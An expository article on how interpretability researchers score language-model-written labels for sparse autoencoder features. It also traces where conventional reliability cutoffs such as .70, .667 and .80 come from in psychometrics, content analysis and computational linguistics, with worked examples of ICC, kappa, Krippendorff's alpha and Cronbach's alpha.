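# Reliability cutoffs and the quality of feature labels in interpretability

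## Feature labels, raters and reliability coefficients

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal activity. For large language models, one common method is to split that activity into thousands or millions of components and attach a short English description to each, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Because millions of descriptions are too many to write or check by hand, researchers have one language model write them and another score them. They use the scores as evidence that a component is understandable, or that one way of splitting the activity gives clearer components than another.

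Such a score depends on a rater's judgement. Psychologists who build tests, communication researchers who sort news stories into categories and doctors who read the same scan have long wanted to know whether repeating a measurement of this kind would give the same result. They devised coefficients to measure this consistency, and certain values (.70, .667, .80) became conventional cutoffs between acceptable and unacceptable data. Interpretability researchers now use the same coefficients and cutoffs.

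### What a feature is

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, each token has a list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and single neurons are hard to interpret because most are active in several unrelated contexts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few parts. Its encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a direction that belongs to that entry, and adds up the results to get an approximation of x:

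x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant, n is the length of the longer list, and d₁ to dₙ are the directions. Each direction is a feature, and f(x), which is never negative, is that feature's activation on the token. Training penalises both the distance between x and x̂ and the total feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild x from a few active features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones were on similar bridges and other monuments. A feature from the smallest SAE was active on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.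 About 65% of the largest SAE's features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, so the sample contained no examples from which to describe them.

Training produces unlabeled directions, so to find out what a feature stands for, someone has to read the texts on which it is active and say what they have in common.

### How an explainer writes a label

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and then to score its own descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a similar pipeline for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Published work calls the resulting text an explanation, an interpretation or a description. "Label" is a shorter name for the same thing, and the person or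 model that writes it is the explainer.

Paulo and colleagues ran the model under study on ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and listed the strength of each activation underneath. They then asked the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe the passages' common pattern concisely. One example in the prompt has three passages with brackets around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

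The choice of passages given to the explainer affects the label it writes. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the feature's whole activation range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy.

### Four ways to score a label

A rater, who can be a person or a model, tests each label. Papers often call a model in this role a scorer or a judge. Some raters grade how well a label fits a passage. Paulo and colleagues gave people four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a label that describes the activation of the tokens. More commonly, raters use the label to make predictions. If the label is right, a rater who knows only the label should be able to tell where the feature is active. Four scores of this kind recur in the literature,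 and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares all of them.

Simulation is the oldest of these scoring methods and comes from OpenAI's work on neurons. The rater reads the label and some text, then predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

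In detection, which Paulo and colleagues introduced along with fuzzing, the rater reads whole, unmarked passages and returns 1 for those that have the feature and 0 for the rest. The rater does not have to find the right token, so a label that correctly describes the type of passage can score well even if it is vague about the exact word.

Fuzzing restores the marks by putting brackets around certain tokens in each passage. The rater judges whether every bracketed token fits the label. In the practice examples that Paulo and colleagues gave the rater, the label is about American football positions. A passage with "tight end" in brackets counts as correct, but one about line coaches with "about" and "men" in brackets counts as wrong, even though its topic is football.

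Because the tasks differ, the same label can get very different scores. Paulo and colleagues report that a label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the rater saw either a bracketed link or some other bracketed text, and could easily tell the two apart. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of the address the feature was active on. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains a verb that seems to fit.

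Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework for checking how well features match their descriptions. The rater gives each passage a 0 if the concept in the label is absent, a 1 if it is partly present and a 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers drop the passages with a 1, rank the others by the feature's real activation, and compute the average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

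pⱼ is the share of the first j passages in the ranking that show the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all passages showing the concept that are among those first j. Suppose six passages remain, and the three that show the concept rank first, second and fourth. The precision pⱼ at those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity is their mean, 0.92. If the three ranked second, third and fourth instead, the purity would fall to 0.64. A high purity therefore means that strong activations occur mostly on passages that show the labeled concept.

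### One invented feature, scored by detection

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of detection in detail. It uses the procedure from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, in which the model GPT-4o mini acts as the rater.

For a hypothetical feature that is active on text about beekeeping, the researchers first collect 29 passages of 21 tokens each. Twelve surround the feature's highest activations. Seven come from the rest of its active range, with stronger activations more likely to be selected, and ten come from random places in the text. If the highest activation in these passages is 8.0, the procedure counts a token as active when its activation exceeds 0.08, one hundredth of that maximum.

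The explainer receives fifteen passages with the active tokens in brackets, ten from the feature's peak activations and five from the rest of its active range. It writes the label "Beekeeping, including hives, swarms and honey harvests".

The test uses the other fourteen passages, shuffled and without brackets: two from the peaks, two from the rest of the active range and the ten random ones. The feature is rare, so we assume it is inactive in all ten random passages. The rater reads the label and the passages, then predicts that the feature is active in passages 3, 6, 9 and 12. It is active in 3, 9 and 12, which mention hives or swarms, but not in 6, a recipe for honey cake. The rater also missed passage 14, which is about a queen that has stopped laying and never mentions bees.

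That makes three correct positives and nine correct negatives, so the detection score is 12/14, or 0.86. A rater that returned an empty list would score 10/14, or 0.71.

Some published detection scores are computed differently. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 silent ones. Van der Ben and colleagues used up to ten of each and replaced accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the success rates on the two groups. The beekeeping rater got 3 of 4 active passages and 9 of 10 silent ones right, so its AUC would be 0.825.

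### Reliability and validity

If the researchers scored the beekeeping label again with a different rater, new passages or slightly different wording, the result might be 0.79 or 0.93. How much such changes matter depends on how far apart the labels' scores are. If some labels score 0.5 and others 0.95, a shift of a few points will rarely change which ones look good.

Reliability expresses this as a proportion: the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between the things scored. For numerical scores, the usual estimate is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

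ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Between-feature variance measures how much features differ in their typical scores, and within-feature variance measures how much a single feature's score changes across repeats. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75, so three quarters of the variation comes from lasting differences between features. The ICC would be 1 if each feature's score were the same on every repeat, and 0 if the scores carried no stable information about how features differ. Estimates from small samples can fall slightly below 0.

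An ICC always refers to a particular kind of repeat. Van der Ben and colleagues computed separate ICCs for changing the text collection, drawing new random passages, changing the explainer and rewording the label. They used the one-way form, ICC(1,1), for random draws because each draw is a new sample that nobody could repeat exactly. For the other changes, every feature goes through the same fixed set of conditions, such as the same two explainers, so they used the two-way form, ICC(2,1).

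Validity is separate from reliability, and concerns whether a score measures what people say it measures. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio (2008) treat reliability as a precondition for validity, since inconsistent judgements cannot all be right. They also point out that consistent judgements can be wrong, as when two witnesses to an event share a prejudice. Similarly, two raters could both take the honey cake recipe for beekeeping and agree perfectly about that passage, even though the feature does not activate on it.

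### Agreement beyond chance

The ICC requires numerical scores. When raters sort items into categories, such as "active" and "silent", the simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items that both raters put in the same category. Observed agreement is hard to compare across studies because some of it is due to chance, and that amount varies. Two people who pick at random among equally likely categories will agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. If there are two categories and both people pick the same one 95% of the time, again at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items.

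Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by asking how much of the agreement that chance leaves open the raters actually reached. With Aₒ for observed and Aₑ for expected agreement, the formula is:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Artstein and Poesio illustrate it with two coders who classify 100 utterances from conversations as statements or requests for information.

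| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so observed agreement is 0.70. The coefficients differ in how they assume coders would behave if they were only guessing.

The coefficient S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, treats all categories as equally likely. With two categories, two coders who guess would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the items, so an observed agreement of 0.70 gives S = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

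Scott's pi, from 1955, estimates the guessing rates from the data and uses the same rates for both coders. Of the 200 judgements in the table, 70 are "statement" and 130 are "request", so the rates are 0.35 and 0.65. Expected agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and pi is 0.341.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. Coder A chose "statement" for 30% of the items and Coder B for 40%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items. They would both choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.348.

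A raw agreement of 70% becomes 0.40, 0.341 or 0.348, depending on how the coefficient models guessing. Kappa is never lower than pi on the same data, and the two are equal when both coders use the categories at the same rates.

With three or more raters, some may agree on an item while others do not, so the usual method counts the pairs of raters who agree. If two raters call an utterance a statement and the third calls it a request, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is 0.33. Joseph Fleiss built a coefficient on this idea in 1971. He named it kappa, which has confused readers because it treats chance agreement the way Scott's pi does.

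*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing judgements, and with numerical ratings as well as categories. For the table above, alpha is 0.344, slightly higher than pi because it corrects for small samples.

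This also applies to feature labels. If two language models do the same detection test, the passages are the items, "active" and "silent" are the categories, and kappa or Krippendorff's alpha can measure how much the models agree. If each model's answers are first combined into a score for each feature's label, the data are numerical and an ICC fits better.

### Two kinds of cutoff

Label scores, reliability coefficients and the cutoffs for each are easy to confuse because they are all decimals, mostly between 0 and 1.

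A label score applies to a single label. In a sample from Paulo and colleagues, the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" has a detection score of 0.95, so a rater using only this label could nearly always tell which passages activated the feature.

A label score's reliability is calculated across a set of features, so a single label has no ICC. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded each label in three ways and scored every version on the same passages, the detection scores for features of Apertus-8B, an open language model, had an ICC of 0.926. Rewording hardly changed the differences between features, but this ICC does not measure whether the labels were good.

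A reliability cutoff is a value that a reliability coefficient has to reach before researchers call the data acceptable. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a "Stability Check", in which researchers repeat the scoring several times, by default with new random draws of passages, and compute the ICC. The scores pass this part of the check if the ICC is at least 0.5, a cutoff taken from Koo and Li's 2016 guideline on reliability research.

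A score cutoff is the label score above which a researcher counts a neuron or feature as interpretable or well explained. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and called these neurons well explained. That 0.8 is a simulation score, unrelated to the .80 in discussions of Krippendorff's alpha.

Labels that pass a reliability cutoff may still fail a score cutoff, and vice versa. If an SAE's labels scored between 0.2 and 0.6, in almost exactly the same order on every repeat, the scores would easily clear an ICC cutoff of 0.5, but no feature would reach a score cutoff of 0.8. The beekeeping label, at 0.86, would clear that score cutoff even if the next draw of fourteen passages put it at 0.6.

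## Where the .70 rule for tests came from

Psychologists and management researchers often report that a questionnaire's reliability exceeds .70. They tend to cite *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally first published in 1967, for this cutoff. Nunnally gave .70 only for the early stages of research. He recommended .80 or more for most of the studies in which people now use the .70 cutoff.

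### Nunnally's standards

Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) went back to the textbook in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*. In the second edition (1978), Nunnally wrote that a satisfactory level of reliability "depends on how a measure is being used". He thought that early in a line of research, using instruments of modest reliability saves time and energy, and .70 or higher is enough. For basic research, which looks at the size of correlations and at differences between group means, he considered .80 adequate. When a lot depends on one person's exact score, he set .90 as the minimum and .95 as the desirable standard.

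The numbers for basic research and for individual decisions stayed the same across all three editions. The number for early research did not.

| Use of the test | 1967 | 1978 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stages of research | .50 or .60 | .70 | .70 |
| Basic research | .80 | .80 | .80 |
| Decisions about individuals | at least .90, preferably .95 | at least .90, preferably .95 | at least .90, preferably .95 |

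A new questionnaire with a reliability of .65 would therefore have met Nunnally's standard in 1977 and missed it a year later. Lance and colleagues found that the surrounding text had hardly changed between editions, and they report no reason for the increase. The 1994 edition, which Nunnally wrote with Bernstein, adds a warning that researchers should never switch to a less valid measure just because it is more reliable.

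### How later researchers cited him

To find out how people used the 1978 edition, Lance and colleagues searched 11 major journals in organisational research and related areas of psychology for the years 2000 to 2004. They found 90 citations of the book, 40 of them for the .70 rule.

Of those 40 articles, 26 applied the rule to basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had asked for .80 or .90. Only four applied it to early research or the development of a new scale, which is roughly the use he intended. Two mentioned .70 as a conventional standard without applying it to a particular study. The other eight cited the cutoff and then used scales that fell below it. The counts do not show what kind of research those eight reported, so the number of articles that followed Nunnally's advice could be somewhat higher than four.

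Lance and colleagues doubt that many of these researchers would describe themselves as saving time and energy with modest instruments. They conclude that anyone citing Nunnally faithfully should nearly always cite .80. They also point out that his section on standards does not mention any method of estimating reliability, including Cronbach's alpha, the estimate that researchers most often compare with .70.

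Some researchers rely on common practice instead of a textbook. Peterson (1994), in *A Meta-analysis of Cronbach's Coefficient Alpha*, collected published values from behavioural research and found averages ranging from .70 for scales of values and beliefs to .82 for job satisfaction. A researcher could use these averages as a guide to what is normal. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, objects that this is circular, since it treats a value as acceptable because people already accept it. He adds that the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, give no minimum value.

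### The same number for agreement within groups

The .70 rule also spread to a coefficient that does not measure reliability. Organisational researchers often average the answers of a team's members to get a score for the team, for example on how supportive its manager is. The average is hard to interpret if the members disagree, so researchers first compute an index of within-group agreement called r_wg, which James, Demaree and Wolf set out in 1984. For a single question, the usual form is:

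r_wg = 1 − (variance of the members' answers / variance of random answers)

If people chose answers on a five-point scale at random, each equally often, the variance would be 2. A team whose answers have a variance of 0.6 therefore gets an r_wg of 1 − 0.6/2, or .70, which by convention is just enough to justify using the team average.

In the same journals and years, Lance and colleagues found 79 articles that cited the 1984 paper in connection with r_wg. Twelve of them cited it as the source of the .70 cutoff, but the paper contains no such cutoff. Neither does a 1982 article by James, which does not mention r_wg. Another 13 articles cited a 1990 paper by George for the cutoff, or cited a paper that had relied on George.

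George's source was a personal communication from James, dated February 4, 1987, which Lance and colleagues describe as a telephone call. The only other original source they could find was James's 1988 book chapter. James uses .70 throughout the chapter's worked examples but never explicitly recommends it. Lance and colleagues found no publications that cited the chapter.

George also said that .70 was the figure Nunnally had given for reliability. Researchers at the time widely regarded r_wg as a kind of reliability coefficient, and James's early papers had called it one. But r_wg is calculated only from the answers within one group, so it doesn't measure the differences between groups that reliability depends on. Suppose nearly every employee of a company, whatever their team, rates their manager 4 out of 5. Each team's r_wg will be close to 1, but the team averages will hardly differ,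 so their reliability could be close to 0.

James and his co-authors accepted in 1993 that r_wg measures agreement, but researchers kept the cutoff. They also applied it to newer versions of the index, where the same number means something else. One version divides by the largest possible variance, which on a five-point scale is 4, when half the group answers 1 and the other half 5. Random answers then score 1 − 2/4, or .50, instead of 0, so .70 is much closer to chance. Lance and colleagues call the .70 cutoff for r_wg arbitrary and its theoretical justification weak. (Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha got their cutoffs elsewhere.)

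### What a reliability of .70, .80 or .90 implies

Nunnally had mathematical reasons for treating early research, basic research and individual decisions differently. They come from classical test theory, in which a person's observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average the person would get over endless independent repeats of the same test. This average is hypothetical, because people remember questions and get tired. Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's observed scores that comes from differences in their true scores, so at a reliability of .70, the other 30% is error.

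The standard error of measurement converts this percentage into points on the test:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. On an intelligence test with an SD of 15, the standard error is 8.2 points at a reliability of .70, 6.7 at .80 and 4.7 at .90. If errors are normally distributed, a person whose true score is 100 will score between 84 and 116 95% of the time at a reliability of .70, and between 91 and 109 at .90. Nunnally noted that even at .90 the standard error is almost a third of the standard deviation, and he found it "frightening" to allow any error when important decisions depend on a score.

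In research on groups, individual errors partly cancel out, and the main cost of unreliability is that correlations look weaker than they are. Psychologists call this attenuation. The observed correlation between two tests is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true scores on two tests correlate at .50 and both tests have a reliability of .70, the expected observed correlation is .35. It rises to .40 if both have a reliability of .80, and to .45 at .90.

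A test constructor can raise reliability by adding items. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test after someone makes it k times as long with items of the same quality:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of .70 raises its reliability to 1.4/1.7, or .82. Ellis notes that the same formula covers extra raters and repeated measurements, so averaging several judgements of an essay, or of a feature label, can also raise reliability. The table combines the three formulas for a ten-item test with a reliability of .70.

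| Reliability | Standard error (SD = 15) | Observed correlation when the true one is .50 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | 8.2 | .35 | 10 |
| .80 | 6.7 | .40 | 18 |
| .90 | 4.7 | .45 | 39 |
| .95 | 3.4 | .48 | 82 |

Going from .80 to .90 takes more than twice as many items and raises the observed correlation by only .05. This explains why Nunnally, in a passage that Ellis quotes, thought that going much beyond .80 in basic research was "often wasteful of time and funds". It also shows how much his standards depend on the time and money that longer tests require. All the quantities in the table change smoothly, with no jump at .70 or .80, so the formulas alone don't determine a cutoff, and someone has to decide how many more items a gain in precision is worth.

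Ellis argues that attenuation does not justify a minimum of .70 or .80 even in group research. Suppose an experiment compares two groups whose true means differ by 0.8 standard deviations. With a perfectly reliable test, the experiment needs 42 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level (one-sided). With a reliability of .10, it needs 388, which is many more but still possible.

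Researchers who want to know the size of an effect can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed effect by the square root of the reliability. If the observed effect is 0.40 and the reliability is .25, the true effect is 0.40/0.5, or 0.80. The reliability must be known accurately for this correction, but it does not have to be high. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such corrections are appropriate, and Ellis accepts that a minimum reliability of .80 may make sense for researchers who do not trust the corrections.

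As an alternative to a fixed cutoff, he derives one from the budget. Let the cost of one participant be 1, of which a share c goes on administering the test. A test k times as long then costs (1 − c) + ck per participant. The power of the experiment depends on the number of participants multiplied by the reliability of the test, so a longer test helps only if its gain in reliability outweighs the loss of participants. For a fixed budget, and using the Spearman–Brown formula, the best value of k is:

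k = √[((1 − reliability) / reliability) × ((1 − c) / c)]

The test's present length is best when k is 1, which happens when its reliability equals 1 − c. If a test takes ten minutes of a one-hour experiment, c is .17 and the efficient reliability is .83. If the test accounts for 7% of the costs, the efficient reliability is .93. When a test's reliability is below the efficient value, the researcher would do better with a longer test and fewer people, and when it is above, with a shorter test and more people.

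Unlike the .70 cutoff, this rule has a stated purpose, but it applies only to experiments that compare group means and to tests that someone could in principle lengthen. Ellis leaves out decisions about individuals, where precision matters for a different reason.

For judging individuals, a test's standard error, which gives the size of the error in points, is more useful than its reliability. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, call it misguided to say that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability passes .80 or .90, and they name the 1994 edition of Nunnally's book as a source of this advice. Nunnally's 1978 passage does use the standard error to argue for .90, but a single minimum ignores how fine a distinction the decision requires. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, gives the example of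 the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admissions test, which is reliable enough to separate a score of 750 from 450 but not from 749.

The standard error is an average over a group, so everyone gets an interval of the same width, even though a test may measure some people more precisely than others. In *Rejoinder*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) therefore want future work on individual decisions to focus on the precision of each person's score. They call the existing minimum standards for reliability in research "quite vague".

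### The dispute over Cronbach's alpha

The formulas above assume that the reliability is known. Researchers normally have to estimate it from one sitting of one test, and most of them use Cronbach's alpha:

Cronbach's alpha = (J / (J − 1)) × (sum of the covariances between items / variance of the total score)

J is the number of items, and the sum counts each pair of items twice. The more the item scores rise and fall together across people, the higher the result. The formula existed before it got its name. Cronbach (1977) recalled that his 1951 paper on it had connected several specialised formulas with an earlier one by Hoyt.

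Before 1951, psychologists usually estimated a test's reliability by splitting it in half and correlating the two halves, but the result depended on how they split it. Cronbach's alpha, introduced in a 1951 paper, removed that choice. By May 2021, Google Scholar listed more than 51,000 citations of the paper.

Cortina complained that researchers compared the coefficient with .70 without considering how many items the test had. A three-item test reaches .80 only if its items correlate with each other at .57 on average, while a ten-item test needs an average of just .28. At .80, both tests' total scores contain the same share of error, so the coefficient still works as an estimate of reliability. The mistake is to treat a high value as a sign that the items are good or closely related, because a test with enough items will pass the cutoff even if they are only weakly related.

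A high Cronbach's alpha also doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. Cortina compares two sets of four items. In one set, every pair correlates at .30. In the other, items 1 and 2 correlate at .70, as do items 3 and 4, but the other pairs correlate at only .10, so the test seems to measure two nearly separate things. If each item has a variance of 1, the covariances add up to 3.6 in both sets and the variance of the total is 7.6. Alpha is therefore (4/3) × (3.6/7.6), or .63, for both sets. The formula uses only the sum of the covariances, so alpha doesn't reflect which items correlate with each other.

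A long test can have a high Cronbach's alpha even when its items measure unrelated things. Ellis describes a test in which half the items measure one thing and half measure something completely unrelated. With four items, alpha is .35, well below Nunnally's figure for early research. With 20 items of exactly the same kind, it is .80, his figure for basic research, although the test is no more coherent. Cortina calculated an alpha of .84 for 18 items that measure three unrelated things. He still considered alpha useful once a separate analysis, such as a factor analysis, has shown that the items have one main thing in common.

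Later critics argued that researchers should stop using the coefficient. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, thought this went too far. Sijtsma had himself criticised the coefficient in 2009, for much the same reasons as Cortina, but had concluded that it remains usable as a lower bound on the true reliability.

Classical test theory includes a proof that Cronbach's alpha equals a test's reliability only if the items' true scores differ only by a constant, so that a person who is two points above average on one item is two points above average on all of them. Otherwise alpha is too low. Alpha is .63 for Cortina's second set of items, but if someone wrote another four-item test on the same plan, with one pair of items for each of the two things measured, the two tests would correlate at .84.

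Cronbach's alpha equals a test's reliability only under a condition that real items almost never meet, and critics had concluded that it was useless in practice. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that no model fits real data perfectly and that a cautious estimate is still informative. They give an extreme example in which alpha fails. The sum of a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar would hardly change if measured again, so its reliability would be close to 1, but alpha would be close to 0 because the three measures are unrelated. Nobody who builds a test carefully would combine such measures, and for milder cases Sijtsma and Pfadt suggest splitting the test into separate parts. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, a later defence, puts the gap between alpha and reliability at no more than a few hundredths when the items come close to measuring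 one thing, though this figure comes from simulations and varies with their design.

If the coefficient is a lower bound, as this defence holds, a test that passes the .70 rule has a reliability of at least .70, but a test with a coefficient of .65 may also have a reliability above .70. The rule will therefore wrongly reject some tests but will not wrongly accept any. This holds for the coefficient's value in the whole population. In a small sample, the estimate can exceed the true reliability, as Sijtsma and Pfadt acknowledge.

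Critics had also argued that Cronbach's alpha can be too high even in the population, if the errors on different items are correlated. Sijtsma and Pfadt answer that the proof treats errors as random and uncorrelated, so anyone who introduces correlated errors is no longer working within the theory. The reply is sound, but it means that the true score includes every influence that would recur each time the test was repeated, such as a confusing phrase that several items share, whether or not the test was supposed to measure it.

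Cronbach came to reject the lower-bound reading of his coefficient. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, quotes a late article in which Cronbach treats the items as a random draw from a large pool. He took reliability to be the correlation between two tests drawn from that pool. His coefficient very slightly underestimates this correlation, but he considered the difference "of no consequence".

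The two readings give different values in Cortina's second example. The expected correlation is .84 with a new test that keeps the same balance between the two pairs, and roughly .63 with a new test whose items come from the pool at random. A researcher who compares "the reliability" with .70 has to say which kind of repeat matters, because this test passes only if the repeat keeps the balance. Sijtsma and Pfadt regard both kinds of true score as thought experiments that nobody can check against real data.

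The cutoff has also affected the values that researchers publish. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach’s Alpha Values at .70* examines more than 30,000 values from journals of the American Psychological Association, 89,000 from industrial and organisational psychology and 67,000 from a database of psychological measures. There are more values at .70 than legitimate measurement practices would produce. Possible causes include publication bias and α-hacking, the article's term for adjusting a scale, for instance by dropping items, until it does well in the researcher's own sample. Both favour samples in which the coefficient happened to be high, so a published value of exactly .70 is weak evidence that the true reliability is at least .70.

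## Where the cutoffs for agreement between raters came from

Nunnally's .70 was a standard for tests, in which each person answers many questions. Researchers who ask several raters to judge the same items mostly use other cutoffs. Content analysts, who categorize messages such as news stories and television programmes, use .667 and .80. Medical researchers label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial", and use similar scales for the ICC. These scales conflict, so a coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on one and too low even for a tentative conclusion on another.

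### Krippendorff's two cutoffs

The cutoffs used in content analysis go back to Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised Krippendorff's alpha. The biography in *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (Krippendorff and Pooley, 2023) dates the coefficient to the late 1960s, when he was at the University of Pennsylvania, working with George Gerbner, the dean of his school, on the Cultural Indicators Project. Later writers take the cutoffs from page 147 of his 1980 textbook, *Content Analysis*.

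In that passage, Krippendorff was describing how content analysts generally judged reliability. They considered values above .8 good and values between .67 and .8 enough for tentative conclusions. Many later sources write the lower figure as .667. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the case for .8 to Krippendorff's remark that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the codings is below .8.

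Unreliable coding lowers the correlation a study can expect to observe, an effect called attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between two numerical codings is .30. If both have a reliability of .80, the expected observed correlation is .24. With 50 items, a correlation must reach about .28 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study would usually miss the relationship. With 400 items, the threshold is only about .10, so even a reliability of .40 for both codings, which gives an expected correlation of .12, would produce a significant result more often than not. The right cutoff therefore varies between studies, depending on the number of items and the strength of the relationship.

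Krippendorff also said that the acceptable level of agreement depends entirely on how the researcher intends to use the coding, and his argument about correlations assumes that disagreements are random. According to Artstein and Poesio's summary of the 2004 edition of his book, he asked for at least three coders working independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Coders who discuss difficult cases, or who have worked together for years, may agree for reasons that outsiders could not reproduce.

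Krippendorff seems to have become stricter about the cutoffs over time. Artstein and Poesio describe the .67 boundary in his 1980 book as "highly tentative and cautious", and they quote him in the 2004 edition as calling even .800 "a pretty low standard".

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, show how a researcher can use a minimum level of reliability. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles about an election portrayed the challenger, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Not everyone rated every article. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, which Hayes and Krippendorff call "a modest degree of reliability".

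Another 40 articles might have given a different value. To estimate how different, they recomputed the coefficient on 10,000 random resamples of the judgements. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. If the research requires a reliability of at least 0.70, the estimated risk that the true value falls short is about 1%. If it requires 0.80, the risk is about 95%, and the data are in "serious trouble". These estimates are useful only after the researcher has chosen a minimum, which the calculation can't determine.

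Other content analysts had not settled on a minimum either. In *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) wrote that there were "no established standards". They cited Kimberly Neuendorf, who had reviewed several methodologists' rules of thumb, including Krippendorff's, and concluded that .90 would be acceptable to everybody and .80 in most situations, but that there was "great disagreement" about anything lower. Lombard and colleagues added that researchers often used .70 for exploratory work and usually set lower standards for Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi because these coefficients are more conservative than simple percentages.

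Many content analysts reported only percentages of agreement, which reach the same cutoffs much more easily. Lombard and colleagues describe a 1985 reanalysis that corrected a sample of published results for chance. After the correction, between a quarter and three quarters of the observations looked unreliable by a lenient criterion, and between half and three quarters by a stricter one.

### How the numbers reached computational linguistics

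In the mid-1990s, computational linguists began asking for evidence that people could agree when they marked up conversations, for example by dividing them into segments, but they had no common way to measure agreement. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, compared four measures from recent studies and found that they bore no relationship to each other and that none accounted for agreement by chance. One counted how often each of seven coders sided with the majority, which guarantees a result of at least 50%.

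Carletta proposed that the field borrow kappa from content analysis, specifically Fleiss's version for several raters. The same passage reported Krippendorff's two cutoffs. Krippendorff had stated them for his own coefficient, but Carletta argued in a footnote that its values are so close to kappa's that his statements hold for kappa too.

The passage kept his caveat about the purpose of the coding and added two more. Kappa values from different studies can be compared only if the coders judged comparable units, because the same segment boundaries would give different values when counted over clauses, words or speech sounds. Marking up conversation may also be inherently harder than sorting newspaper articles by subject, so Carletta left open whether the field could reach reasonable agreement.

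Carletta's papers give different figures for the level of agreement below which, according to Krippendorff, associations between two coded variables often disappear. The 1996 paper gives .7, while the 2008 paper with Reidsma, which cites the same book, gives .8.

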